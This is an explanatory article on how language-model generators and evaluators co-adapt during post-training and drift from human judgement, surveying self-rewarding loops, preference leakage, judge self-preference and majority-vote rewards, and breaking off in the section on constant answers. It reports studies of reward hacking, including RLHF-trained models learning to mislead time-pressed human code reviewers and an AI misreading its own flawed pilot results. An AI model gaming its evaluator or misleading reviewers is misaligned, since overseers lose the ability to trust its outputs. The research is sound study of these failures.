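# Co-adaptation of synthetic data generators and evaluators, and drift from human judgement

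## What does it mean for a generator and an evaluator to train on each other?

Developers train a modern language model in two broad stages. First, the model learns to predict text from a large collection of documents. Then, in post-training, developers teach it to give useful answers. People used to supply most of the post-training data by writing good answers or picking the better of two. Because that work is slow and expensive, developers now use models for much of it. One model writes the answers, and the same model or another selects which ones to train on.

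The *generator* is the model that writes the training data or the answers; many papers call it the policy. The *evaluator* is whatever scores, ranks or filters the generator's output. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) uses "evaluator" just as broadly, for proof checkers, test suites and human raters as well as for models. A *judge* is an evaluator that is itself a language model. A *reward model* is an evaluator trained to output a single number for an answer's quality.

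In *co-adaptation*, the generator learns from the evaluator's judgements, and the evaluator also changes, either because it learns from the generator's output or because the two share weights (the learned numbers that fix a model's behaviour). This can be useful, since an evaluator that improves along with the generator can still distinguish the generator's good answers from its bad ones. But the two can also come to agree with each other while both move away from what people judge good, or from what works in use. This growing gap is called *drift*. It is related to model collapse, in which models lose quality or variety through repeated training on the output of earlier models. An *anchor* is information from outside the loop that keeps correcting it, such as human labels, real data or executed tests.

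### One loop, round by round

Chen and colleagues trace the first widely noticed loop of this kind to *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, a January 2024 paper by Yuan, Pang and colleagues at Meta and New York University. Developers usually train a reward model on human preferences, freeze it, and then train the language model against it. Yuan and colleagues objected that the quality of the frozen reward model limits all the training that follows. They instead let the language model grade its own answers, so that its grading could improve along with its writing.

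The researchers began with Meta's Llama 2 70B and two small seed datasets from Open Assistant, a public collection of human-written conversations. The first held 3,200 prompts with good human answers. The second held 1,630 grading examples, each with a prompt, an answer, a short justification and a score out of 5. People had ranked the answers in Open Assistant but had not written justifications, so the researchers had a model write them and kept only the gradings whose order matched the human ranking. Ordinary supervised training on both datasets produced M1, the first working model and the starting point for the rounds that followed.

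1. A model writes new prompts in the style of the seed prompts. In the main experiments this was a separate, fixed model, Llama 2-Chat, and not the one in training.
2. The current model writes four different answers to each prompt.
3. The same model, now working from a grading instruction, scores each answer from 0 to 5. The instruction adds points for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. Because the scores vary from one attempt to the next, the model grades each answer three times and the average counts.
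4. The highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers form a *preference pair*: two answers to one prompt, with one marked as better. If the scores are equal, the researchers drop the pair.
5. The model trains on the pairs, and the resulting model starts the next round.

M1 produced the 3,964 pairs used to train M2, and M2 produced the 6,942 used to train M3. The first of the paper's three iterations is the supervised stage, so the model trained on its own pairs only twice.

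Both the grading examples and the wording of the grading instruction mattered a great deal. Without the examples, the model's scores bunched at 4, most pairs were ties, and the two rounds yielded only 541 and 429 usable pairs. A model that had seen no grading examples ranked pairs of answers the same way people did 65.1% of the time with the additive instruction, but only 26.6% of the time with one that described five quality levels. A good deal of human judgement therefore entered this loop through a page of instructions and fewer than two thousand graded answers.

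The results were good for their time. With GPT-4 comparing the answers, M2 beat M1 on 55.5% of test prompts and lost on 11.7%, while M3 beat M2 on 47.7% and lost on 12.5%. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a leaderboard on which GPT-4 compares each model's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo, the win rate rose from 9.94% to 15.38% and then 20.44%. The authors also compared answers to 50 prompts themselves, without knowing which model had written which, and ranked the models in the same order. But average answer length more than doubled between M1 and M3, and Yuan and colleagues note that length tends to correlate with estimated quality. Scores also fell on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, from 57.5 to 53.1, and on Natural Questions, a test of factual recall, from 35.5 to 31.9, while scores on MMLU, a test of broad knowledge, stayed flat. The authors had expected little improvement on such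 tests because the seed prompts barely cover the same material.

The grader's agreement with human rankings rose from 78.7% of pairs for M1 to 80.4% and then 81.7%, although the researchers had added no new grading examples after the seed set. They suggest that grading is one more instruction to follow, so a model that follows instructions better also grades better. This is evidence that an evaluator can improve inside its own training loop. However, the test used human-written answers from Open Assistant, so the figures show that the model still ranked human answers much as people do. They are weaker evidence of how well it ranked the longer answers it had begun to write, which a further round would have to sort.

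Yuan and colleagues wrote that the improvement "likely saturates in real-world settings", and left open whether reward hacking (raising the evaluator's score without improving what it was meant to measure) could occur in their setup. Later work fits the expectation of saturation. *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) names diminishing preference signals as a critical limitation of the method, meaning that the model learns less each round from the contrast between the chosen and the rejected answer. It proposes taking the two answers from models at different stages of training. In *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations* (2025), where the model in training was a judge of answers about images, the average gain was 10% in the first iteration and about 3% in each later one, so improvement had slowed but not stopped after four iterations.

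### How pairs become training

A preference pair can train either side of a loop. For a reward model, the usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns the scores of two answers, r(A) and r(B), into the probability that a person picks A:

P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Because the probabilities depend only on differences between scores, adding ten points to every answer to a prompt changes none of them. A raw score is therefore meaningful only in comparison with the scores of other answers to the same prompt.

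For a generator, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to learn from pairs without a separate reward model, and the self-rewarding loop uses their method. It makes the better answer more probable and the worse one less so, measuring both against a frozen reference copy of the model. For a better answer w and a worse answer l, training minimises

−log σ( β · [ log(π(w)/π_ref(w)) − log(π(l)/π_ref(l)) ] )

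where π is the generator's probability for an answer, π_ref is the reference copy's, σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β sets how tightly the reference holds the generator back. Nothing in the expression depends on who marked w as better. A label from a person and a label from a judge have exactly the same effect.

The method also gives the most weight to pairs that the generator currently ranks in the opposite order to the label, based on its probabilities relative to the reference. This focuses training on the generator's mistakes when the labels are correct, but a wrong label gives the generator its strongest push on a pair it had already ranked correctly.

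*KL divergence* measures how far a model's output probabilities have moved from those of a reference model. It is the average, over answers the trained model writes, of the logarithm of the ratio of the trained model's probability to the reference model's. If the reference model gives two possible answers 50% each and the trained model gives them 90% and 10%, the KL divergence is about 0.37. For identical models it is zero. When developers train a generator by reinforcement learning, they usually subtract a multiple of this number from the reward. Rafailov and colleagues write that this penalty keeps the generator near the kind of answers on which the reward model is accurate, and that it preserves variety.

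The number measures how far a generator has moved but not whether its answers have improved, so a large change can be for the better and a small one for the worse. It also depends on which model is used as the reference. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a loop in which each round takes the latest model as its new reference, so modest steps can add up to a large distance from the original model.

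### Score, human judgement and real utility

So far "better" has meant whatever the evaluator scores higher. It could also refer to *human judgement*, which is what people say when they look at the answers, or to *real utility*, which is how well an output does its job, for instance whether a program passes tests that played no part in training. Human judgement and real utility are different, and an experiment from 2024 shows why people can't be treated as the final authority on quality.

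Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured all three in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the standard practice of training a generator against a stand-in for human ratings.) For programming, they observed that people check code by writing a couple of simple tests, so they rewarded the model when its program passed the two simplest tests available. This reward's correlation with human ratings was 0.59, close to the 0.63 correlation between one person's ratings and another's. After training, students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether each program was correct. The share they approved was 14.3 percentage points higher for the trained model's programs than for the original's, while the share that passed the full set of tests barely changed. The students' error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7%.

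The results were similar for questions about long reading passages, where the model had to pick an answer and argue for it. Training raised human approval by 6.0 or 9.4 points, depending on the reward model, but hardly improved correctness. With the reward model built for that task, the checkers accepted 65.1% of wrong answers, up from 41.0%. They had three minutes per question, and more time would presumably have helped. The models were also small, at seven billion parameters, and are now old. Still, much human feedback comes from hurried checking, and here training made human judgement a worse guide to real utility.

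The invented figures below show how the pattern might look over several rounds of the loop, for a model that writes programs for the same set of tasks each time.

| Round | Programs the evaluator passes | Programs human reviewers approve | Programs that pass unseen tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 60% | 55% |
| 2 | 71% | 65% | 58% |
| 3 | 80% | 66% | 57% |
| 4 | 88% | 65% | 52% |

In round 2 the model improves on every measure. From round 3 the evaluator's score keeps rising, but human approval stays flat and the programs get worse. The gap between the evaluator's score and the score on the unseen tests grows from 7 points to 36. This is drift because the gap grows. An evaluator that always scored 7 points too high could still rank the four models correctly.

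The loop produces only the evaluator's column by itself; someone has to pay for the other two. If the evaluator has also been training, even that column is hard to interpret, because the evaluator that passed 88% of the programs in round 4 differs from the one that passed 62% in round 1.

### Which side moves, and where people come in

Loops differ in whether the evaluator moves at all, and there are three common arrangements.

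With a *frozen evaluator*, only the generator trains. In standard RLHF, people compare answers, a reward model learns from their choices, and the generator then trains against that fixed reward model. Human information enters once, before the generator's training begins, and it need not consist of labels. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, a language model gives feedback under written principles, and a reward model trained on that feedback then stays fixed. A generator can still exploit a frozen evaluator. In the programming experiment, the model learned to satisfy two simple tests that never changed. The gap between the evaluator's scores and human judgement can also widen as the generator moves on to kinds of answers that no human rater saw. The evaluator's faults, however, do not change during this training.

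A *separate evaluator that developers update* is a second model that trains alongside the generator. The updates may use fresh human labels, human-written texts or no new human information. *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (2026) trains a judge together with the generator, using samples of human writing as the outside information. In a test on abstracts of grant applications to the US National Institutes of Health, the judge's accuracy on the generator's current output repeatedly fell and recovered, as happens when two models adjust to each other. Human experts mistook the generator's abstracts for real ones 55% of the time, up from 44% before this training.

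*J-Zero* (2026) sits near the other end. In this system, a Challenger writes tasks, a Solver answers them and a Judge scores the answers. The loop starts from no training data, so whatever the Judge learned from people came before the loop. The paper describes "Judge co-adaptation" as a way to keep the supervision suited to the latest Solver. The Judge's accuracy on RM-Bench, an outside test of reward models, rose slightly over the run, from 92.61% to 93.95%, so an evaluator without new human labels need not get worse, at least by that test.

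In the remaining arrangement, *one model fills both roles*, as in the self-rewarding loop. Every update to the generator therefore also updates the evaluator, even if no one intended to change how it grades. People supply the seed data and the grading instruction, and the designers decide how much human input to add after that, if any. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* adds none, since an answer's reward is simply the logarithm of the probability that the model itself assigns to it. *AudioRSI* (2026), which trains a model to reason about sound recordings, bases part of the reward on the known answer to each question. A copy of the model also compares several of the model's lines of reasoning in pairs, and each line earns a bonus based on how it fares against the others. The known answers keep the reward tied to accuracy, while the model's own judgements decide between lines of reasoning that the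 outcome check scores equally.

Some systems fall between these types. In *Aligning Large Language Models by On-Policy Self-Judgment*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) used human preferences to train a single model both to answer and to pick the better of two answers. They then made two copies, training one further as the generator and keeping the other frozen to judge its answers. The copies may well share blind spots because they come from the same model, but only the generator changes during this further training, so in terms of who adapts to whom, the evaluator is frozen.

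Co-adaptation in the full sense requires both the generator and the evaluator to change, so it can't happen with a frozen evaluator, however badly the generator exploits it. It can happen when developers update a separate evaluator or when one model serves as both generator and evaluator.

### How common such loops have become

The best available indication of how much research exists is a July 2026 survey by Chen and colleagues, which covers 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 on AI systems that take part in their own improvement. Chen and colleagues class 318 of these papers as self-evaluation, meaning work that tries to design, strengthen or evolve the evaluator itself, and 82% of those appeared in 2026. Another 340 papers concern models that train on data, rewards or teaching signals they produce themselves.

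The collection is a sample rather than a census, and it includes results from an extra search, aimed partly at self-evaluation, that favoured recent work. Since 74% of the whole collection dates from 2026, the figure of 82% is less striking than it first appears. The category also includes fixed judges, grading checklists and tests of judges, so not all of the 318 are co-adapting loops. The original search alone is better evidence of growth. It found fewer than ten papers a quarter in early 2024 and roughly 500 in the second quarter of 2026.

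In their survey, Chen and colleagues count at least five cases in 2026 in which researchers independently decided that a fixed evaluator could not supervise an improving system and set the evaluator to improve as well. In one case, a model's self-written tests evolved together with the code they check; in another, the criterion of success evolved too. Chen and colleagues consider it unsettled whether this escapes the problem of a loop that confirms its own errors or "merely gives it a second story". They also find that a person still audits the outcomes in nearly all the work they surveyed. Fully closed loops that rewrite their own evaluator remain rare in the published literature, though they add that outsiders can see only what the leading companies choose to publish about their own practice.

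Some developers use the same model as both generator and evaluator. The Chinese developer Kimi says on its K2 page that the model acts as its own critic on tasks that no program can check, such as writing a research report, while tasks with checkable answers still supply ordinary rewards. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a family of models with up to 1.6 trillion parameters, describes replacing the conventional reward model on hard-to-verify tasks with the generator itself, which scores answers against written criteria. Reinforcement learning trains the model in both roles at once. According to the report, this makes the scoring highly robust and requires "only a minimal set of diverse human annotations".

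## What must the two sides share for their errors to agree?

An evaluator can make many mistakes without sending the generator in the wrong direction. Suppose a judge prefers the worse answer in a random 20% of preference pairs. Correct labels then outnumber wrong ones by four to one for every kind of answer, so training still moves the generator the right way, only more slowly. Now suppose instead that a fifth of the pairs compare a long, padded answer with a short, exact one that people prefer. If the judge always picks the padded answer but labels every other pair correctly, its accuracy is still 80%, but the generator learns to pad because every label on those pairs rewards padding.

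Errors reinforce each other when the generator tends to write what the evaluator overrates. If a judge overrates padding but the generator never pads, the bias does no harm, because no pair contains a padded answer for the judge to reward. The generator's tendencies could match the evaluator's biases because the two were trained on the same text, because one was derived from the other, because the same style is familiar to both, or because they use the same weights.

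### A shared history

Generator and evaluator can drift away from human judgement within a single conversation, without any training. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) used one model to both grade and edit 23 college application essays written by people. The judge, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 with a grading prompt, scored each essay from 1 to 10 for conventions (grammar and punctuation), depth, details, style and overall quality, and suggested changes. The author, the same model with an editing prompt, then revised the essay. Five edits produced six versions of each essay, including the original. Both roles used the same written criteria.

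The researchers let the author and the judge each see either the last round of the exchange or the last three, which made four settings. Every essay went through all four, so each model produced 92 chains of edits. For comparison, 23 paid annotators with a background in the humanities rated the essays by the same criteria. Three annotators rated each version, and nobody rated two versions from the same chain. The researchers also ran a second copy of the judge, which saw one essay at a time with no history and did not influence the edits.

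With GPT-3.5, the judge inside the loop and the human raters gave the original essays similar scores. The judge's scores then rose and levelled off, while the human scores fell at the end. The copy of the judge without the history stayed close to the human raters. Since that copy had the same weights and criteria, shared weights and criteria aren't enough to produce the gap without the history.

The gap between the judge's scores and human scores also depended on whether author and judge saw the same history. When they did, the scores diverged even if each role saw only one earlier round, and they diverged further with three. When one role saw more than the other, the gap was not statistically significant. Pan and colleagues suggest that a shared history leads both roles to exploit the same misreading of the criteria. The scores for individual criteria are consistent with this. Human raters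 agreed with the judge that grammar and punctuation kept improving, but they found that depth, details and style stopped improving after one edit or got worse.

With GPT-4, the judge's scores were still too high, but the human scores also rose in the later edits, so the gap was smaller. That gives some reason to expect a smaller gap with today's much stronger models, although two models from 2023 are weak evidence of a trend. Each setting also had only 23 essays, too few to rule out a gap where Pan and colleagues found no significant one. The author and judge were always the same model, so the experiment doesn't show whether two different models would develop the same errors after reading the same exchange.

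In training, it is easy to keep the evaluator from seeing earlier rounds. The model in Yuan and colleagues' self-rewarding loop, for example, grades each answer without any record of them. Earlier rounds are harder to hide when a system drafts, criticises and revises its own work in one long session, especially if developers then use the final drafts and their scores as training data.

### Shared ancestry

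A judge can also influence a generator it has never interacted with, if the generator learned from text written by the judge or a related model. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) study a setup in which a data generator writes answers, a student model trains on them, and a judge scores the student. *Preference leakage* is the part of the student's score caused by a relationship between the data generator and the judge.

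Li and colleagues distinguish three relationships between a data generator and a judge. The two can be the same model. One can inherit from the other, meaning that developers made it by training the other model further or by training a model on the other's output. Or the two can belong to the same family, as two versions of GPT do, with a similar design and overlapping training data.

In the main experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers trained one copy of Mistral 7B and one copy of Qwen 2.5 14B on each set of answers. They started from versions with no instruction training, so that these student models would not already have another model's style. The three models that wrote the answers then judged the students in pairs on two sets of test questions, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0.

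Their measure asks whether a judge gives its own student more wins than another judge gives the same student. Write WR(i, j) for the win rate that judge j gives to the student of model i. The preference leakage score for models i and j is

½ · [ (WR(i,i) − A_i) / A_i + (WR(j,j) − A_j) / A_j ]

where A_i is the average of the win rates that the two judges give to student i, and A_j is the same for student j. If the judges agree, the score is zero. If each judge gives its own student 62% of the wins and the other judge gives that student 38%, the average is 50% and the score is 24%.

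That is about what Li and colleagues found for the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini when each model judged its own student. The score fell as the relationship became more distant:

| Relationship of data generator to judge | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 28.7% | 18.4% | 23.6% |
| Inheritance, same prompts | 17.8% | 20.7% | 19.3% |
| Inheritance, different prompts | 18.3% | 26.3% | 22.3% |
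| Same family, same series | 10.1% | 7.6% | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 3.3% | 2.2% | 2.8% |

In the inheritance rows, a student of the judge generated the training data for a new student. The judge's preferences therefore persisted through two rounds of imitation with little loss, and new prompts did not weaken them. This matters for drift because developers now train models on other models' output so often that they may not know which judges a generator descends from.

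The effect did not appear everywhere. For GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, the average score was −0.1% with Mistral students and 1.7% with Qwen students. Scores this close to zero could mean that neither judge favoured its student, but the measure compares the judges only with each other, so it would also be near zero if both overrated the same style to the same degree.

A check against human labels is therefore more informative. Li and colleagues collected pairs of answers that people had already judged, in which one answer came from a model related to GPT-4, such as Vicuna, and had GPT-4 judge them again. GPT-4 reversed the human verdict more often when people had rejected the related model's answer than when they had preferred it, a difference of 17.8 percentage points. Adjusting GPT-4's scores with a separate set of examples reduced the difference to 7.3 points.

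Students seem to pick up mostly style from their judges. When the researchers asked the judges to identify their own students' answers, accuracy was between 30% and 53%, about what guessing would give or worse. Yet BERT, a small language model trained for the purpose, could tell which of the three students had written an answer 82.4% of the time. So the answers do have recognisable features, and these can sway a judge that can't identify its own student's answers. In another test, a separate model rewrote the answers to remove features of style, format or wording while keeping the content. For the GPT and Gemini pair, the leakage score fell from 17.5% to 9.0% when style features were removed, 9.8% for format and 11.2% for wording. For Llama and Gemini the drop was smaller, from 18.8% to about 14.5% at best. Mathematical questions, which leave little room for taste, showed the least leakage.

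The training method also made a large difference. The 23.6% comes from students that copied full answers. The score was 5.2% when the large model only chose between two answers and the student learned from those choices through direct preference optimization. Self-rewarding loops also train on choices between answers, so a single round should transmit much less of the judge's preferences than copying does. But these loops run for several rounds, and Li and colleagues tested only one round. They also found that leakage grew with the share of synthetic text in the training data, with no threshold below which it disappeared.

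#### Families without a training link

Relatedness can bias a judge's verdict even when the judge had no part in training the model it judges. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had four families of open models (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5) judge one another's answers. The study used a larger and a smaller model from each family, and no judge saw its own answers. Every family judged every pairing on 194 prompts, with the answers shown in both orders, for a total of 9,312 judgements.

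Favouritism is hard to separate from quality. The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers 62.0% of the available support, 7.6 points more than the 54.4% they got from the other three judges. The naive comparison, between a judge's support for its own family and its average support for the others, puts the Qwen judge's bias at 16 points, because it gave the other families 46.0% and Qwen wrote the best answers. The Yi judge also favoured its own family by 7.6 points, giving Yi 49.7% when the other judges gave it 42.1%, but it looks impartial by the naive comparison because it gave the other families 50.1%. Awuni and colleagues found a correlation of 0.95 between the naive measure and the quality of a family's answers.

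By the corrected measure, all four judges favored their own family's answers, by 3.4 to 8.4 points and 6.7 on average. The effect did not shrink when the researchers accounted for human verdicts on a subset of the pairs, though those verdicts are a rough guide, since two annotators agreed on only 266 of 400 pairs. The judges also changed their choice on 55.4% of pairs when the researchers swapped the order of the answers. The study counts such pairs as ties, which removes the influence of order but probably hides some family preference.

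Familiarity may be part of the explanation. The researchers measured how probable each judge found the word fragments in each answer. Text from the judge's own family was about twice as probable per fragment as text from other families. Once they allowed for this, the family effect in their statistical model fell by 61%. They treat this result as descriptive rather than as proof of cause, since something else about a family's text could make it both more predictable and more attractive to the judge.

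This possible link matters a great deal in a loop because a generator writes text to which it assigns high probability, and a closely related judge will tend to assign that text high probability too. If the judge scores text higher for being predictable, the generator's most typical answers gain an advantage regardless of their merit. The loop analysed in *Why Self-Rewarding Works* is the extreme case, since its reward is the model's own log probability.

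### Do judges favour their own writing?

*Self-preference*, a judge's tendency to rate its own or a related model's output above its merit, is the best-known suspected cause. In *LLM evaluators recognize and favor their own generations* (2024), Panickssery and colleagues tested for it on summaries of news articles. The judge scored each summary from 1 to 5, and the researchers compared its scores for other sources' summaries with those for its own. If GPT-4 gave Claude 2's summary 2.0 and its own 3.0, the result for Claude was 2/(2+3), or 0.4, where 0.5 would mean equal treatment. GPT-4 was clearly better than two weaker models at recognising its own summaries, and the researchers linked recognition to preference.

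A self-preference score doesn't show that the preference is undeserved. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) gives rival explanations. The model's own output may really be better, or it may just be more familiar. The model may also regard a certain style as good and so both write in it and reward it, in which case its preference is really for the style. The paper also notes that the evidence linking recognition to preference was correlational.

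To separate bias from quality, researchers need an outside opinion on which answer is better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) gets this opinion from three "gold" judges, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, and counts the tested judge's preference as bias only to the extent that it goes beyond their verdict. By this measure, both the style of the answers and the tested judge's post-training data affected the bias. But the gold judges are also language models, and if they all share a preference with the tested judge, the measure will count that preference as quality.

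In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) identified another confound, which remains even when the outside verdict is correct. A judge that couldn't answer a question may also be unable to tell a right answer from a wrong one. It will then sometimes vote for its own wrong answer out of confusion, and a study that counts those votes will report them as self-preference.

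The control compares two probabilities. The first is the probability that the judge votes for its own answer when that answer is worse than a rival answer. The second is the probability that it votes for another model's answer that also lost to the same rival answer. The judge wrote neither answer in the second comparison, so a wrong vote there can't be self-preference. The first probability minus the second is the self-preference that remains.

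Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the apparent self-preference exceeded the control. When Roytburg and colleagues repeated the news-summary experiment, the effect reversed. GPT-4 voted for its own inferior summaries just under half the time, but it voted for other models' inferior summaries 18 to 23 percentage points more often. That result rests on fewer than two hundred of GPT-4's summaries, and GPT-5 judged which were inferior, so it's better evidence against a strong self-preference in GPT-4 than for a bias against its own summaries.

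*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a different method. Ten judges scored selections that they and other models had made. Kimi K2.6 showed the largest gap between its scores for its own selections and for others', but nearly every other judge also ranked Kimi's selections among the best. After controls for quality, no significant self-preference remained on average on any criterion, though individual judges varied a good deal. The raw gap came from differences in quality and from two judges that barely distinguished good work from bad.

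Some self-preference remains after these controls, and larger models show more of it. On MMLU, a test of broad knowledge, Llama 3.3 70B voted for its own losing answers 65.4% of the time, 23.3 points more than for other models' losing answers. For Qwen 2.5 72B, the figures were 62.0% and 19.3 points. Both results are based on fewer than sixty questions, but the Qwen models showed the effect across several kinds of task. Having the judge reason step by step before voting did not reliably reduce self-preference.

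#### The errors that remain

In a training loop, the votes that Roytburg and colleagues subtract matter as much as the ones they keep. Llama's 65.4% falls by 23.3 points when another model wrote the losing answer, but Llama still votes for that answer 42% of the time. A generator that trains on these votes learns from the mistakes whatever their cause. The mistakes come on questions that the same model also gets wrong when it answers. Roytburg and colleagues note that many earlier studies found that models judge best on the tasks they perform best. A model in both roles therefore gives its least reliable labels on the questions where the generator most needs correction.

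The harm depends on whether the judge votes for its own wrong answer more than half the time. In most of the combinations of judge and test that Roytburg and colleagues report, it did so less than half the time, so its votes contained some useful information even on questions it had failed. Where the rate was above 50%, as with the larger models on MMLU, training on the votes would on average push the generator towards its own wrong answers. Rewarding a model for matching the majority of its own answers is the extreme case, because its most common answer counts as correct even when it is wrong.

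Self-preference in the strict sense, a judge's general bias toward its own work, also plays no role in some loops. In the self-rewarding loop, the model grades four of its own answers to each prompt, so this bias raises every score and leaves the order unchanged. The judge can still make errors because it favours particular features of its own style or lacks knowledge. Self-preference matters when the judge compares the generator's answers with someone else's, and most of all when the alternative is human writing.

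In *AI AI Bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and other models to choose between products, or between academic papers, based on descriptions written by either a person or a model. The models consistently tended to choose those with model-written descriptions. Marginal Revolution's *Do LLMs favor outputs created by themselves?* (2025) quotes a large experiment on job applications, in which models preferred résumés they had written to human-written ones, even after controlling for content quality. The bias against the human résumés ranged from 68% to 88%. A preference for machine-written text is only an error if people don't share it, and readers may well like a polished product description. But a developer who mixes human examples into the training data to limit drift could lose much of their benefit if the judge scores them lower for sounding human.

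A model that interprets its own work can also miss its own mistakes. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a case from the research group Epoch AI, which grades models on tasks from its own work by the standards it applies to employees. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment with a token budget too small for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. The same model then interpreted the results and treated the missing answers as a key finding about the tested models. This single case is not evidence of self-preference, since the model wasn't choosing between its own work and anyone else's. But a loop that rewarded such a report based on the model's own interpretation of it would still reinforce the mistake.

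### Shared weights

When one model is both generator and evaluator, all the conditions above can apply at once. Because the two roles share weights, training for one may also disturb the other, though this need not happen. In the self-rewarding loop, training on preference pairs improved both the model's answers and its agreement with human rankings. However, Yuan and colleagues trained both roles on fairly similar text, which may have helped.

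Batjargal and Tomuro (2026), in *Co-Evolving Policy and Reward for Code Generation*, tested a case where the roles look very different. They trained a 3-billion-parameter coding model, Qwen2.5-Coder, on 311 short programming problems. They froze the original weights and trained only an *adapter*, a small set of added weights that made up about 1% of the total. In both versions of the experiment, the model wrote several programs for each problem, a computer ran them, and training reinforced the programs that passed more tests than the others in their group.

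One version stopped there. The other reused the programs for two more kinds of exercise that updated the same adapter. In the first, the model had to say which of two programs was correct. In the second, it saw a failing program with its error message and had to write a working version. The idea comes from SPARK, a method its developers had used for reasoning tasks. The hope was that learning to assess and repair code would also make the model better at writing it.

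After five rounds, the two versions compared as follows. HumanEval is a set of 164 programming problems that neither version saw in training, and the model solved 79.6% of them at the start.

| After round 5 | Execution only | With assessment and repair |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence from the original model | 0.0024 | 0.0822 |
| Pass rate on training problems | 67.2% | 65.7% |
| HumanEval, solved at first attempt | 79.6% | 77.1% |
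| Average length of training programs, in tokens | about 180 | 95 |

The second version had moved about 34 times as far from the original model, despite training under a stronger penalty for moving, but it showed no gain on HumanEval or in repair. In round 6 its pass rate on the training problems peaked at 69.6%, while its HumanEval score was 77.4%, still below the starting point. (A server fault ended the other run after round 5, so there is no comparison for that round.) The model fixed 4 of 34 failing programs before training and 3 of 36 at the end.

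Batjargal and Tomuro attribute the change to the mixture of targets. The answer to a comparison is a single token, while a solution is a whole program, and one small adapter had to produce both. The shrinking programs fit that explanation, as does the preliminary study, in which fewer extra exercises and a stronger penalty led to much less change.

The reward and the comparison labels both came from running the programs. The model's own assessments never determined its reward, so its errors as an evaluator could not spread to the generator. The experiment measures interference, in which learning the second job changed how the model did the first, even with correct labels. In a loop where the model's verdicts do set the reward, interference would add to any shared errors.

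The result is also fragile. The researchers ran each version only once, and they accept that a 2.5-point gap on HumanEval, about four problems, could be chance. They put more weight on the KL divergence and the program lengths. The second version also received more training updates, so some of its movement may come from extra training of any kind. Repair had twenty times the weight of comparison, so the experiment mainly tests learning to write and repair, with very little judging. Batjargal and Tomuro suggest giving each role its own adapter on the same base model, and knew of no earlier test of that arrangement for code.

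### How the conditions rank

Shared ancestry has the best evidence. Li and colleagues and Awuni and colleagues used different models and designs, each with some check against human labels, and both found that judges favour related models. The size of this bias is less certain than its direction. It ranges from almost nothing to more than 20% on the leakage score, depending on the pair of models and the training method. Neither study followed a loop between generator and evaluator over several rounds.

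Shared gaps in competence come next. Roytburg and colleagues provide extensive data, and the mechanism requires no assumption about how models treat their own output. However, most of the judges they tested were small by current standards, and stronger models will fail on different, presumably harder questions. Self-preference in the narrow sense ranks well below this. It exists in some models, but most of what earlier studies measured was something else.

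Pan and colleagues' essay experiment comes closest to showing drift itself, because it is the only one here that follows a working loop and compares it with fresh human ratings at every step. It ranks third because it is small and old. The claim that sharing weights is harmful in itself has the weakest support, since it rests on one run of one small model and the improvement in the self-rewarding loop counts against it.

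Given this ranking, developers can't rely on a judge's name to tell how independent it is. A second model trained on the first one's output may share more errors with it than two copies of the first model share when only one has the whole conversation in its context. Choosing a judge from another family should remove part of the familiarity effect, but it won't help with questions that both families get wrong.

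## What happens when a model is rewarded for agreeing with itself?

Some training methods compute the reward from the generator's own answers, without a judge, so the evaluator changes whenever the generator does. Researchers mostly study these methods on mathematics problems, because they can withhold the true answers during training and use them afterwards to check how well the reward matched correctness.

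The simplest such reward is a majority vote. The model answers the same prompt n times, and an answer y earns

r(y) = 1 if a(y) = a_maj, and 0 otherwise

where a(y) is the final answer that y arrives at and a_maj is the most common final answer among the n attempts. The reasoning before the final answer has no effect on the reward. Training makes answers that scored above the average for their prompt more probable and the rest less probable.

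Suppose the correct answer to a problem is 42 and the model makes eight attempts.

| | Correct majority | Wrong majority |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers | 42 five times, 36 twice, 40 once | 36 four times, 42 three times, 40 once |
| Average reward | 0.625 | 0.5 |
| Push on each 42 (reward minus average) | +0.375 | −0.5 |
| Push on each 36 | −0.625 | +0.5 |

The vote rewards the same answers as an answer key would when the majority is correct. If the majority wrongly answers 36, however, the vote rewards 36 and penalises 42, whereas an answer key would have given each 42 a push of +0.625 and each 36 a push of −0.375. The wrong answer then becomes more common and is likely to win the next vote by a larger margin. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this feedback and reports that the share of problems with a wrong majority rises sharply with difficulty.

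Voting can still produce better labels than a single attempt, on average. If a model gets a problem right 60% of the time and otherwise always makes the same mistake, a vote over eight attempts picks the right answer about 71% of the time, with ties broken at random. If the model gets the problem right only 40% of the time, the vote is right about 29% of the time.

### The same answer to every prompt

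A model that answers 1 to every prompt always agrees with itself, so it earns the maximum reward on every attempt, as would a model that solved every problem every time. Training may therefore produce whichever behavior is easier to learn, which on hard problems is the constant answer.

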